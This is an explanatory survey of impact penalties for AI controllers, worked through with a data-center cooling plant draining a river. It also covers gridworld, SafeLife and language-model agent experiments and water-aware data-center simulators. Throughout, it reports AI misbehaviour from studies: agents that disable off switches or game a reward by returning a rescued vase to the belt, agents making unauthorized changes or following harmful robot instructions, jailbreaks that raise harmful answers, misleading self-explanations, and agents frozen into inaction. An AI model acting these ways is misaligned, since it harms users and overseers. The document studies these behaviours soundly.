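The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. It equals γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and it equals 0 if x is unreachable.

Suppose a cooling plant draws on a storage pond that can be full, half full or dry. The controller can lower or raise it by one level per step, but if the pond dries out, its clay lining cracks and it never holds water again. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities are:

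| Pond now | Full | Half full | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Half full | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dry | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is a full pond. If the controller leaves the pond half full, only the full state becomes less reachable, by 0.1, so the deviation is 0.1/3, or 0.033. If the controller drains the pond, the reachability of the full state falls by 1 and that of the half-full state by 0.9, so the deviation is 1.9/3, or 0.63. The penalty for draining the pond is therefore 19 times the penalty for lowering it to half. With γ = 1, lowering it to half would carry no penalty, because the controller could refill it.

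The exact calculation is feasible only in very small environments. A plant with 20 sensors, each with ten possible readings, has 10²⁰ states, and the formula requires the reachability of each state from others. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) suggest using a sample of representative states instead.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues (2019) replace states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue, and the penalty measures how much each action changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

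R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect under goal i if it took action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The sum in the denominator rescales the penalty so that the units of the auxiliary goals do not affect it.

In an example with made-up values, the pond controller has three auxiliary goals:

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After draining the pond | Change |
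|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the pond full | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep the cooling water cold | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Keep the pond empty | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | | 11 |

The penalty is 11/10, or 1.1, times λ. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, draining the pond costs 0.74 points.

The penalty applies when the controller becomes better at keeping the pond empty, as well as when it becomes worse at the other two goals. It covers gains because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues (2018) note that a penalty on all change also discourages improvements.

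The auxiliary goals do not have to include the one people care about. Turner and colleagues (2019) found that even randomly generated goals made agents more careful in small artificial worlds. Their explanation is that a change that affects an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to affect its ability to achieve others. For example, spilled paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor.

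### Choosing λ

In the pond example, suppose that using half the water saves 1 point and using all of it saves 1.5, and that the controller receives the relative reachability penalty once, at the end. If λ is below 0.83, the controller drains the pond. If λ is above 30, it uses no water. Between those values it uses half, so a designer could choose λ imprecisely and still get a sensible result.

A small change removes this safe range. Suppose the first half of the water saves only 0.05 points, because running the pumps cancels nearly all of the benefit, while using all of it still saves 1.5. A cautious designer starts with a high λ and gradually lowers it until the controller does something useful. The controller uses no water until λ falls to about 2.4, then drains the whole pond, and no value of λ makes it stop at half.

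In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) warn that a designer might take a million small steps through settings at which an AI does nothing, then step over the safe settings to a dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues add that other common ways of tuning λ have the same problem. In a plant, trial and error would also have to take place in a simulation, because operators might discover that λ is bad only when the AI ruins the pond.

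In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) base the penalty's weight on the probability that the agent's objective will be corrected. They assume that the agent starts with an imperfect objective and that at each step its designer reveals the true one with probability p. The best policy then trades off reward under the agent's current best guess against the ability to achieve whatever objective it may receive. In one version of the result, a loss of that ability has a weight of p/(1 − p), which is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 1 when p is 0.5. If the designer will never reveal the true objective, the weight is zero and the agent has no reason to preserve that ability.

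This derivation provides a principled reason for using impact penalties, which have been criticized as ad hoc, and it gives λ a meaning. It also shows that the penalty protects the agent's usefulness after a correction. Harm done before the correction counts only if the agent's current guess about the objective includes it.

Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends these penalties to agents built on language models and tunes λ during use.

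### Low-impact AI and future tasks

Armstrong and Levinstein considered a much more powerful AI, one that could take over the world in pursuit of a goal like making paperclips. Their baseline is a world in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on, much like the no-agent world in Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophe. They would describe the worlds with and without the AI using millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. They expect that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these measurements.

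If the penalty is based on probabilities, an AI is not penalized for accidents that nobody could foresee. If an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter who then decides a close election, making breakfast has a large but unpredictable effect, so it should not count as high impact.

Requiring low impact also rules out large benefits, such as deflecting an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein get around this by having two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each AI plans as if the other were off, in which case the laser would miss and its own answer would change nothing. With both on, the laser hits and deflects the asteroid.

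Side effects matter because people may later want something else from the same environment. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues (2020) therefore gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to do possible future tasks. On its own, this bonus would encourage the agent to take food away from people, since some future task might involve the food. To prevent this, the method adds a hypothetical second agent that starts the future task from the baseline state, and gives credit only when both agents have reached the goal. If they need n and n′ steps, the credit is γ^max(n, n′), where γ is the discount factor. In a world without randomness, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

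### What would "doing nothing" mean in a cooling plant?

Most of these penalties assume that some default, such as doing nothing, is harmless. Lindner and colleagues object that doing nothing can be disastrous in tasks that need continuous control, such as driving on a highway, and they call designing safe baselines for these tasks an open problem. In a cooling plant, doing nothing could mean stopping the pumps. The servers would then overheat, so the controller would be penalized for keeping them cool. Doing nothing could also mean sending no new commands, which leaves every set point unchanged. That is probably harmless for five minutes but may not be on an afternoon when the computing load doubles.

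A harmful default also means that the agent isn't penalized for causing the same harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2018), an agent is driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means crashing, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Many plants have a fail-safe mode that takes over when the controller stops sending commands. If that mode runs every spray at full flow, a controller that does the same all summer has no measured impact on the river.

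For a cooling plant, the control system that ran it before is usually a better default. The penalty then applies only to the effect of the new controller, not to the effect of the whole facility. At the imaginary riverside data center, where AI raised evaporation from 1.5 to 1.6 million liters a day, the controller would be penalized for the extra 100,000 liters but not for the other 1.5 million, however low the river. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) accept this consequence. They treat the baseline as what happens by default, whether or not it is safe, and don't hold the agent responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. Environmental assessors make a similar choice when they define a "no action" alternative in an impact assessment.

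Nobody can observe what the old system would have done, so the designer needs to simulate it using the actual weather. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) conclude that the two branches being compared, one with the old system and one with the new, should share the same chance events, but say it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulation.

### Rivers without sensors, and effects that come late

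A penalty can only measure changes in what the state includes. If the state lists only temperatures, flows and power inside the plant, two worlds that differ only in the condition of the river are the same state. Their deviation is zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ. Osogami (2025) raises a general form of this objection in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, arguing that the need to observe the environment has largely confined impact measures to simple grid worlds.

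Adding a gauge would include the river's level in the state, but not its fish or insects. A designer who chooses which of these to measure must again list harms in advance, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Armstrong and Levinstein propose including so many variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the stock exchange in Shanghai, that important changes show up somewhere. This could work for an AI that changes the whole world, but a controller that dries up one stream might not affect variables like these.

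Even a river with good sensors may respond too late for a penalty to count the effect. Pumping groundwater in summer, for example, can lower a spring months later. The planning agents in Turner and colleagues (2019) simulate nine steps ahead, or 45 minutes for a controller that acts every five minutes. At their default discount factor of 0.996 per step, an effect one week away also has only 0.03% of the weight of an immediate one. Giving half weight to an effect six months away would require a factor of about 0.999987, and Turner and colleagues found that learning takes more data as the factor approaches 1.

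A longer simulation would also need a better assumption about what the controller does next. Standard rollouts assume that it takes one action and then stops acting, so a controller that turned on the sprays for an hour would be penalized as if it had left them on indefinitely. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating an agent's actual policy instead.

### Ten plants on one stream

The 10-megawatt plant in the drought example evaporates 5 liters of water a second. Suppose ten such plants share a stream that carries 100 liters a second, and its fish need at least 60. Together the plants take 50 liters a second, so only 50 remain and the fish die.

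Each controller calculates its impact by comparing the stream with and without its own withdrawal. If one plant stopped withdrawing water, the flow would be 55 liters a second and the fish would still die, so every controller calculates its effect on the fish as zero.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact, and suggest making each one indifferent to the others' existence and outputs. This may help against AIs that split a harmful plan among themselves. But if each cooling controller plans as if the other nine were off, it expects 95 liters a second to remain and again counts no harm. Their asteroid example relies on the same effect to produce a good outcome.

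Penalizing liters instead of fish would help, because each plant would be penalized for the 5 liters it takes. However, if λ allows one plant to take 5% of the stream, it allows all ten to do the same. Someone has to set a limit for the whole stream and divide it among the plants. No controller can do this by examining its own effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) noted that existing work had studied the side effects of single agents, and left settings with several agents for future research.

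### The controller's options and the wetland

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself could still do. Suppose a wetland lies downstream of the plant, beyond any pump or valve the controller operates. If the wetland dries out, the controller can still produce every temperature and flow it could before. As long as its auxiliary goals concern only the plant, none of the Q values change and the penalty is zero.

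If the state includes the wetland, losing it adds to the penalty, because every state with a living wetland becomes unreachable. But the formula doesn't account for how much a wetland is worth. For example, the state might also include an indicator lamp that cannot be replaced once it burns out. With γ = 1, losing either the lamp or the wetland makes half of all states unreachable, for a deviation of 0.5. Losing the other as well makes another quarter unreachable. Losing the wetland therefore adds the same penalty as losing the lamp, or half as much if the lamp has already burned out.

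Krakovna and colleagues (2018) suggest correcting such results by learning from human feedback which states to weight more heavily. The wetland would then count for more than the lamp, but only as far as the people giving feedback knew and cared about the wetland. The measure would also still treat a recovered population as no loss. For example, if a dry summer killed all the frogs and others moved in the next year, the wetland would be back in its earlier state.

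In *Be Considerate* (2021), Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues object that earlier penalties count only the agent's own future abilities. They propose that an agent also consider its effects on others, including "passive or reactive processes such as climate or waterways". When the agent finishes its task, it receives a weighted sum of its own reward and the value that others can expect from the state it leaves behind. In a variant meant to discourage harm without rewarding help, improvements over the starting state earn nothing extra, but the agent could still do some harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

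This is the right kind of change for a wetland, but it requires a value function for one. An ecologist might base it on water depth and the length of the wet season, and would probably leave something out. A cooling plant's task also never ends, so the plant would need another version from the paper, in which the agent shares in others' rewards as it goes along.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also considers more than the agent, with an objective based on a fair aggregate of people's power over time. This objective would protect a wetland that people use, but not necessarily one that nobody visits, because its loss might not reduce anyone's power.

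### Good changes, bad changes and chaos

Lindner and colleagues also object that the size of a change does not indicate whether it is bad. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. Some of the reactions it can choose release harmless gases such as oxygen, and others release toxic gases. The penalty favors the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic. Raising λ eventually shuts the plant down, and lowering it allows more waste of either kind.

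The same thing could happen with a cooling plant's water. If the penalty counts liters, it is the same for a liter of clean water returned to the river as for a liter of salty blowdown. If it counts change in either direction, a controller that cuts the riverside data center's evaporation from 1.5 to 1.4 million liters a day gets the same penalty as one that raises it to 1.6 million. Penalizing only increases would fix the evaporation problem, because here the designer already knows which direction is worse.

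The general reply is that attainable utility preservation lets designers choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value. Lindner and colleagues agree that such goals can separate good effects from bad ones. But they add that impact penalties were supposed to avoid the need to write value functions for everything outside the task, and that these functions can be wrong in the same ways as the original objective.

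They also raise a problem with environments where small causes have large effects. A cooling tower's plume slightly alters the air around it, and in principle the weather weeks later. An agent that could predict such effects would expect every action to change the world enormously. It would then do nothing unless λ were very low, and a λ that low might not prevent real harm. More accurate prediction makes this problem worse, but an agent also needs accurate prediction to avoid side effects. Following Armstrong and Levinstein, they suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, averaged over all other disturbances. A cooling tower barely changes the probability of a storm on any given day, so its effect on the weather would add almost nothing to the penalty. They did not yet know of a method that could do this.

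Their most practical suggestion for a plant is to treat a high penalty as a reason to ask a person. A controller about to draw far more water than the old system would have could stop and ask the operator, who may know about the drought. The measure of harm could then be less accurate, since it would only have to detect unusual behavior. This approach would still miss effects that no sensor detects, and harm that ten plants cause together while each behaves normally.

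## Experiments with impact penalties and language-model agents

Researchers first tested impact penalties in gridworlds, small artificial worlds in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent learns by trial and error to earn a reward, usually for reaching a goal square. The agent can also damage something in the world, but its reward does not account for that damage. The researchers measure the damage with a separate score that is hidden from the agent.

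### Boxes, sushi and vases

Krakovna and colleagues (2018) compared relative reachability, attainable utility and a simpler measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. They combined each measure with the three baselines and averaged the results over 20 runs. On their scale, 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 is the harmful behavior that each world encourages.

In one world, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A slightly longer route leaves the box where it can be moved back. An agent without a penalty took the short route and scored 0. With either relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent scored close to 1, and the only drawback was the longer route. The simpler measure made no difference, because it gives the maximum penalty for moving the box in either direction.

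In two other worlds, some penalties made agents behave worse. In the sushi restaurant, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8 because it usually left the customer's dish alone by chance. With a starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both lowered the score to 0, because the agent took the dish off the belt. In the other world, the agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. It scored 0.98 without a penalty, but 0 with the discounted version of relative reachability and an inaction baseline, because it collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise inaction baseline prevented both failures.

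Turner and colleagues (2019) tested attainable utility preservation in five similar worlds:

| Harm to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Returning a rescued vase to the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
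| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The table makes relative reachability look worse than it is. Turner and colleagues tested it with an inaction baseline and a penalty only for losses, but they expect it would pass all five tests with the design choices they used for their own method. Their method also depended on planning ahead, since a version that compared only the next step failed the off-switch test.

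The penalty reduced task performance only slightly when its weight, λ, was moderate. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal in any of these worlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer achieve the auxiliary goals, so it would gain 1 point for the task and lose λ points to the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one with the best hidden score. This is a fair way to show that a penalty is flawed, since one that fails at its best weight would probably fail at the others. But the method requires knowing which effects are harmful, and an impact penalty is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. A designer who doesn't know that low water kills fish would have no such score for choosing the weight of a cooling controller's penalty.

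### SafeLife

Gridworlds like these have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. Disturbing one cell can destroy a pattern or set off changes that spread. Wainwright and Eckersley considered side effects a large unsolved problem and thought that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large.

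In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents for building gray patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The agents could also destroy green cells, which the reward ignored. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each episode with those that would have existed if the agent had never acted.

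The gridworld experiments had given every state a random value, which was impractical here because there were billions of possible states. Instead, the agent moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the world into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The penalty applied to any action that changed the agent's ability to do so, and no part of the procedure singled out the green cells.

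| Task | Side effects relative to no penalty | Reward relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a simple, static world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty, surprisingly, increased reward by helping the agents learn faster. A penalty can do this only while an agent still has something to learn, because it can't improve a policy that already earns the maximum reward. If a cooling controller already runs its plant well, a penalty would more likely reduce its savings.

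The experiments also included a penalty for every cell that differed from its initial value. In two of the three static tasks, this protected the green cells better than attainable utility preservation, but the agents earned less reward. In the world where new cells appeared at random, the agents usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. A river is more like that world than the static ones, because its level changes whatever the plant does.

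The size of the improvement varied widely between runs and settings. In a second set of runs on the simplest task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% in the first set. Side effects tended to increase as the agents trained in a greater variety of worlds. Using several auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of the gridworld result, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agents more cautious, and at higher values they stopped moving.

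### From artificial worlds to a cooling plant

The bad incentives in these experiments should also appear in a real plant, because they follow from how the penalty works. The percentages will probably differ, since they changed even between two sets of runs on the same task.

The same training would be impractical in a real plant. The SafeLife agents trained for five million steps, and a controller that acts every five minutes would need about 47 years to take that many. The 100,000 random steps alone would require nearly a year of random pump and fan settings.

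SafeLife agents could also see the green cells, whereas a plant's sensors typically cannot detect the fish. Turner and colleagues had not tested their method in worlds that the agent could only partly observe.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Researchers have continued to adapt these penalties since 2025. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline for an agent that imagines an action's consequences before taking it. Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals with a panel of overseers, such as small language models, that score each action an agent proposes. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a designated safe action.

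The method also adjusts λ during use. λ rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after a harmless one, so the long-run rate of harm settles near a target the operator chooses. In a text adventure game, setting the target at 15% reduced avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

This method would solve the problem of choosing λ for a plant only if someone reported the harm. If nobody measured the stream, every decision would count as harmless, and λ would keep falling while the stream dried up. Late reports are less of a problem, since Overman and Bayati show that the effect of a bounded delay shrinks over time. But a 5% target is loose for a controller that makes 288 decisions a day, because it allows about 14 harmful ones. Overman and Bayati also warn that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

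### What language models say about the environment

A gridworld agent learns about vases only from its reward and penalty, but a language model is trained on text about droughts, fish and wetlands, so it might avoid ecological harm without any penalty.

Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, tested 22 models on seven kinds of environmental risk:

- direct pollution and spills
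- misconduct in recycling
- overexploitation of resources such as fisheries and groundwater
- encroachment on habitats
- damage to biodiversity
- poor environmental decisions, such as ones that sacrifice the long term
- AI's own footprint, including its energy and water use

This part of the benchmark tests written answers rather than actions. GPT-4o, itself one of the 22 models tested, graded the answers. When the researchers asked their questions directly, six models gave no harmful answers and 14 others gave harmful ones at most 5% of the time. The scores imply about 20 questions per category, so a model averaging 0.7% gave one harmful answer out of 140.

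The researchers then added jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The rate of harmful answers rose to 59% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 32% for Llama 3.3 70B, but four models still gave none. Tong and colleagues write that several models exceeded 50% in multiple categories, but in their published scores only DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did.

Jailbreaks matter less for a cooling plant because its operator has no reason to use them. Direct questions are more relevant, but they can make the harm more obvious than a table of pump speeds does. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) argues that models generally protect life in obvious moral dilemmas, but that this doesn't show a built-in inclination to protect living systems.

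*Bioalignment* (2026) tested language models with 50 prompts about engineering problems and found that they tended to favor synthetic solutions over biological or biologically inspired ones. Further training on as little as half a million tokens (short pieces of text) shifted two small models toward the biological options. However, a model that favors biological solutions is not necessarily more likely to avoid harming living things.

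### From answers to actions

*ForesightSafety Bench* includes a separate test of side effects, in which models use software tools. The test counts unauthorized operations, excessive resource use and security risks. The table compares selected models' rates of harmful environmental answers with their rates of side effects.

| Model | Harmful answers, asked directly | Harmful answers, with jailbreaks | Side effects when using tools |
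|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6% | 11.1% | 1.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 10.4% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 1.4% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7% | 32.0% | 50.0% |

The table shows that a model can give almost entirely harmless answers and still act carelessly. The side effects in the last column were not environmental, so the table doesn't show that these models would harm the environment. Another part of the benchmark gave models dangerous instructions for a robot. Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with 72% of the instructions that could physically harm people, animals or other robots.

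*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change the models made with a list of changes the user had authorized. For example, if the user asked for a reply to a customer about an outage, a comment on an internal ticket about the same problem would be unauthorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

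The paper reports that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. This overstates the rate for clear requests, which is 4.1%, because the scoring automatically counts every run with an ambiguous request as successful. In 38.8% of runs with an ambiguous request, the models made a change without asking, although their instructions told them to ask.

Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the item was linked to others, such as a series of meetings or a ticket in another system. Parts of a cooling plant are linked too, since a new water temperature affects the chillers, towers and fans. But a check for unauthorized changes would not protect the river, because the controller that keeps evaporating water in a drought uses only set points it is allowed to change, and the harm comes from what happens to the water afterward.

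An operator also can't assume that a model that scores well on one safety test will do well on another. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four tests. Agreement among the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings and four unrelated rankings would average 0.25.

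### Fish stocks and long tasks

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tested whether language models could share a living resource. In one scenario of its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If each takes 11, the lake holds 90 tons after one month, 70 after two and 30 after three, and the agents empty it in the fourth.

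Most models exhausted the resource. Even the best one sustained it for the full 12 months in fewer than 54% of runs. These models were from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Communication between the agents was critical to sustaining the resource, and they did much better when a prompt led them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. Agents running the ten cooling plants that share a stream need to consider the same question about their own use of it.

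In *BioBlue* (2025), Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models simple tasks lasting many steps. Some tasks required the model to keep a quantity near a target, as a body does with its temperature, and another required it to harvest a renewable resource sustainably. Models often behaved well at first, but then began maximizing a quantity they were supposed to keep within limits, or pursued one objective and neglected the rest, and usually did not recover.

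A short test would miss this kind of failure. The failure is especially relevant to cooling, which mostly involves keeping temperatures within a range while balancing several competing objectives. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 26,000 decisions in a three-month summer, far more than any of these language-model tests required in a single run.

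## Simulated data centers with water and carbon in the objective

Data center simulators model pumps and weather, unlike gridworlds and question sets, and they measure energy, carbon and sometimes water in physical units. Researchers can therefore run the same simulated plant with different rewards and compare the results.

### How a data center simulator works

The simulator in *DCcluster-Opt* (Guillen-Perez, Naug and colleagues, 2025) advances in 15-minute steps, because cooling plants take minutes to respond and data on prices and carbon intensity arrive at about that interval. At each step it reads records of incoming computing jobs, weather, electricity prices and the grid's carbon intensity. The job records come from two months of activity on an Alibaba cluster with more than 6,500 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The researchers extended these records to a full year by repeating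 their daily and weekly patterns.

The controller then acts, for instance by raising the temperature of the air supplied to the servers or by sending a job to another site. A thermal model works out the consequences. The jobs determine how much power the servers draw, and that power heats the air passing through the racks. The heat that the cooling plant must remove each second is

Q = m · c · (T_return − T_supply)

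Here m is the mass of air moved per second, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of air by one degree, and the two temperatures are those of the air returning from the servers and the air supplied to them. The model uses Q and the outdoor conditions to calculate the power used by the chiller, pumps and fans. Fan power rises with the cube of airflow, so moving twice as much air takes eight times the power.

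Finally, the simulator calculates the reward, which may leave out flows that the model tracks, such as evaporation from the cooling towers. One cooling controller in *DCcluster-Opt* trained for two million steps, which would take 57 years in a real plant.

### Cooling controllers rewarded for saving energy

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) simulates liquid cooling. It builds on a digital twin (a detailed computer model) of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. One group of controllers sets the temperature of the water leaving the cooling towers, and loses reward in proportion to the towers' power use. Another group sets the coolant's temperature and flow at the server cabinets, and loses reward in proportion to the servers' temperatures.

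The comparison controller follows a "trim and respond" rule adapted from an industry guideline. It raises the coolant temperature by 0.1 °C whenever no server needs more cooling, and lowers it by 0.3 °C per request once there are at least two requests. The researchers tested a small plant with two towers and five cabinets:

| Controller | Average tower power | Time servers spent at 20–40 °C |
|---|---|---|
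| Rule | 237.3 kW | 76.9% |
| Learned control of towers only | 246.5 kW | 79.2% |
| Learned control of cabinets only | 217.4 kW | 77.1% |
| Learned control of both, best version | 206.5 kW | 95.6% |

The best version used 13% less power than the rule. But the controller that managed only the towers used 4% more, even though it was rewarded only for low tower power. Naug and colleagues attribute this to the rule still running the cabinets, which they say moved the valves aggressively. On larger plants it had not trained on, the best version used between 20% less and 2% more power than the rule.

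They also trained language models to imitate the learned controller. The best, a Qwen model, used less tower power and kept the servers cooler than that controller did. The models could also explain their settings in words. In one explanation, which a human expert rated among the better ones, the model wrote that the decision "aligns with global decarbonization efforts", although the reward includes neither carbon nor anything else outside the plant. The simulator calculates evaporation in the towers, but the reward doesn't include it either. An operator could easily mistake such an explanation for evidence that the controller takes the environment into account.

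SustainDC, a simulator released in 2024, covers a single data center, including its cooling, its battery and the timing of its flexible work. Many of the same researchers had earlier built DCRL-Green, which Sarkar, Naug and colleagues (2024), in *Sustainability of Data Center Digital Twins with Reinforcement Learning*, designed for training controllers to reduce carbon emissions. *DCcluster-Opt* runs a copy of SustainDC for each of its sites, and Guillen-Perez and colleagues used it to train a cooling controller. At each step the controller could raise the supply air temperature by 1 °C, lower it by 1 °C or leave it alone, within a range such as 18–27 °C. It lost reward for the site's total power use and for settings close to either limit, with an optional penalty for overheating. The researchers then compared it with fixed set points over a simulated July at five sites:

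| | Fixed set points | Learned controller | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1,037.9 MWh | 921.3 MWh | −11.2% |
| Carbon dioxide | 308.7 tonnes | 273.1 tonnes | −11.5% |
| Cost | $92,401 | $81,300 | −12.0% |
| Water used on site | 7,253 m³ | 7,493 m³ | +3.3% |

In discussing this comparison, Guillen-Perez and colleagues mention the savings in energy, carbon and cost. The extra water appears only in their table.

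This looks like the neglect that theory predicts, but the simulator's water figures are unrealistic. They imply that the sites used 7 liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity, when even a plant that relied on evaporation alone should need only about 1.5. The reported increase in water use is also doubtful. The learned controller left 11% less heat to remove, so a real plant would evaporate more water only if it removed a larger share of its heat that way. The increase may come partly from the simulator's formula, which estimates water use from outdoor conditions and how far the tower cools its water.

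Counting the water used at power stations could also turn the net increase into a net saving. The electricity saved would spare about 136 cubic meters of water at gas-fired stations. That is less than the 240 cubic meters of extra water in the table, but more than the roughly 50 that would remain if the site's use were scaled down to a realistic level. The river beside the data center would lose water in either case.

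Adding equipment that warms nearby offices with waste heat cut water use to 7,093 cubic meters, less than with fixed set points, because less heat reached the cooling towers.

### Moving work between sites

The main controller in *DCcluster-Opt* is a scheduler. It sends each job to a site in California, Germany, Chile, Singapore or Australia, or postpones it. Its reward has terms for electricity cost, carbon, the cost and emissions of moving data, and missed deadlines. Water is missing, and none of the simulator's seven built-in reward terms covers it, so a user who wanted to reward saving water would have to write a new one. The researchers compared the learned scheduler with simple rules:

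| Scheduler | Cost | Carbon dioxide | Water | Late jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every job where it arrives | $101,349 | 328 tonnes | 7,394 m³ | 0.02% |
| Choose the lowest carbon intensity | $99,845 | 311 tonnes | 7,336 m³ | 1.3% |
| Choose the lowest electricity price | $94,119 | 325 tonnes | 7,355 m³ | 1.2% |
| Learned | $92,401 | 308 tonnes | 7,253 m³ | 25.5% |

The learned scheduler used 2% less water even though it wasn't rewarded for saving water, probably because it also used less energy. However, it finished a quarter of the jobs late. Guillen-Perez and colleagues attribute this to a low penalty for lateness, which they say led the scheduler to postpone too many jobs. But postponement can't be the main cause, because a version that couldn't postpone jobs finished almost the same share late.

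The water column adds up liters from five countries without weighting them by local scarcity. In one example, the scheduler moved jobs to a simulated site in Norte Grande, Chile's desert north, because electricity there was clean and cheap at the time. The total could therefore fall while water use rose where water is scarcest.

### Weighting water by scarcity

Talukder, Rahim and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Bits and Drops*, address this problem by counting each liter according to how scarce water is where and when somebody consumes it. Their scheduler minimizes the following sum over all sites and time steps:

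Σ [ c + α · (σ_on · w_on + σ_off · w_off) ]

Here c is carbon emissions, w_on is the water the data center consumes, and w_off is the water consumed by the power stations that supply it. Each σ is a scarcity factor, and α sets how much scarcity-weighted water counts relative to carbon.

The scarcity factors come from AWARE-US, an existing model that estimates how much water remains in each US county each month after people and ecosystems have taken what they need. Each factor is a national reference value divided by the local one, so a county with half the reference amount left has a factor of 2. Factors range from 0.1 to 100. For power stations, the researchers averaged the factors across each grid region, giving more weight to stations that generate more. They applied the factors to 4,147 US data center locations and found that nearly 75% have above-average scarcity in at least one month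 a year.

A scheduler may choose a different site depending on whether it minimizes carbon, liters of water or scarcity-weighted water. Suppose it can run a job in Arizona on nuclear power, or in New England or California on gas. By the paper's regional figures, power stations consume 2.83 liters per kilowatt-hour for nuclear power in the Southwest, 1.01 for gas in New England and 1.25 for gas in California. The other inputs are made up. Every site has a PUE of 1.2. The data centers in Arizona and New England each consume 1.5 liters on site per kilowatt-hour of computing, and the one in California consumes 0.5. The scarcity factors are 10 in Arizona, 0.5 in New England and 20 in California, both at the data center and at its power station.

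| Per kilowatt-hour of computing | Arizona, nuclear | New England, gas | California, gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 0 kg | 0.48 kg | 0.48 kg |
| Water | 4.9 liters | 2.7 liters | 2.0 liters |
| Scarcity-weighted water | 49 liters | 1.4 liters | 40 liters |

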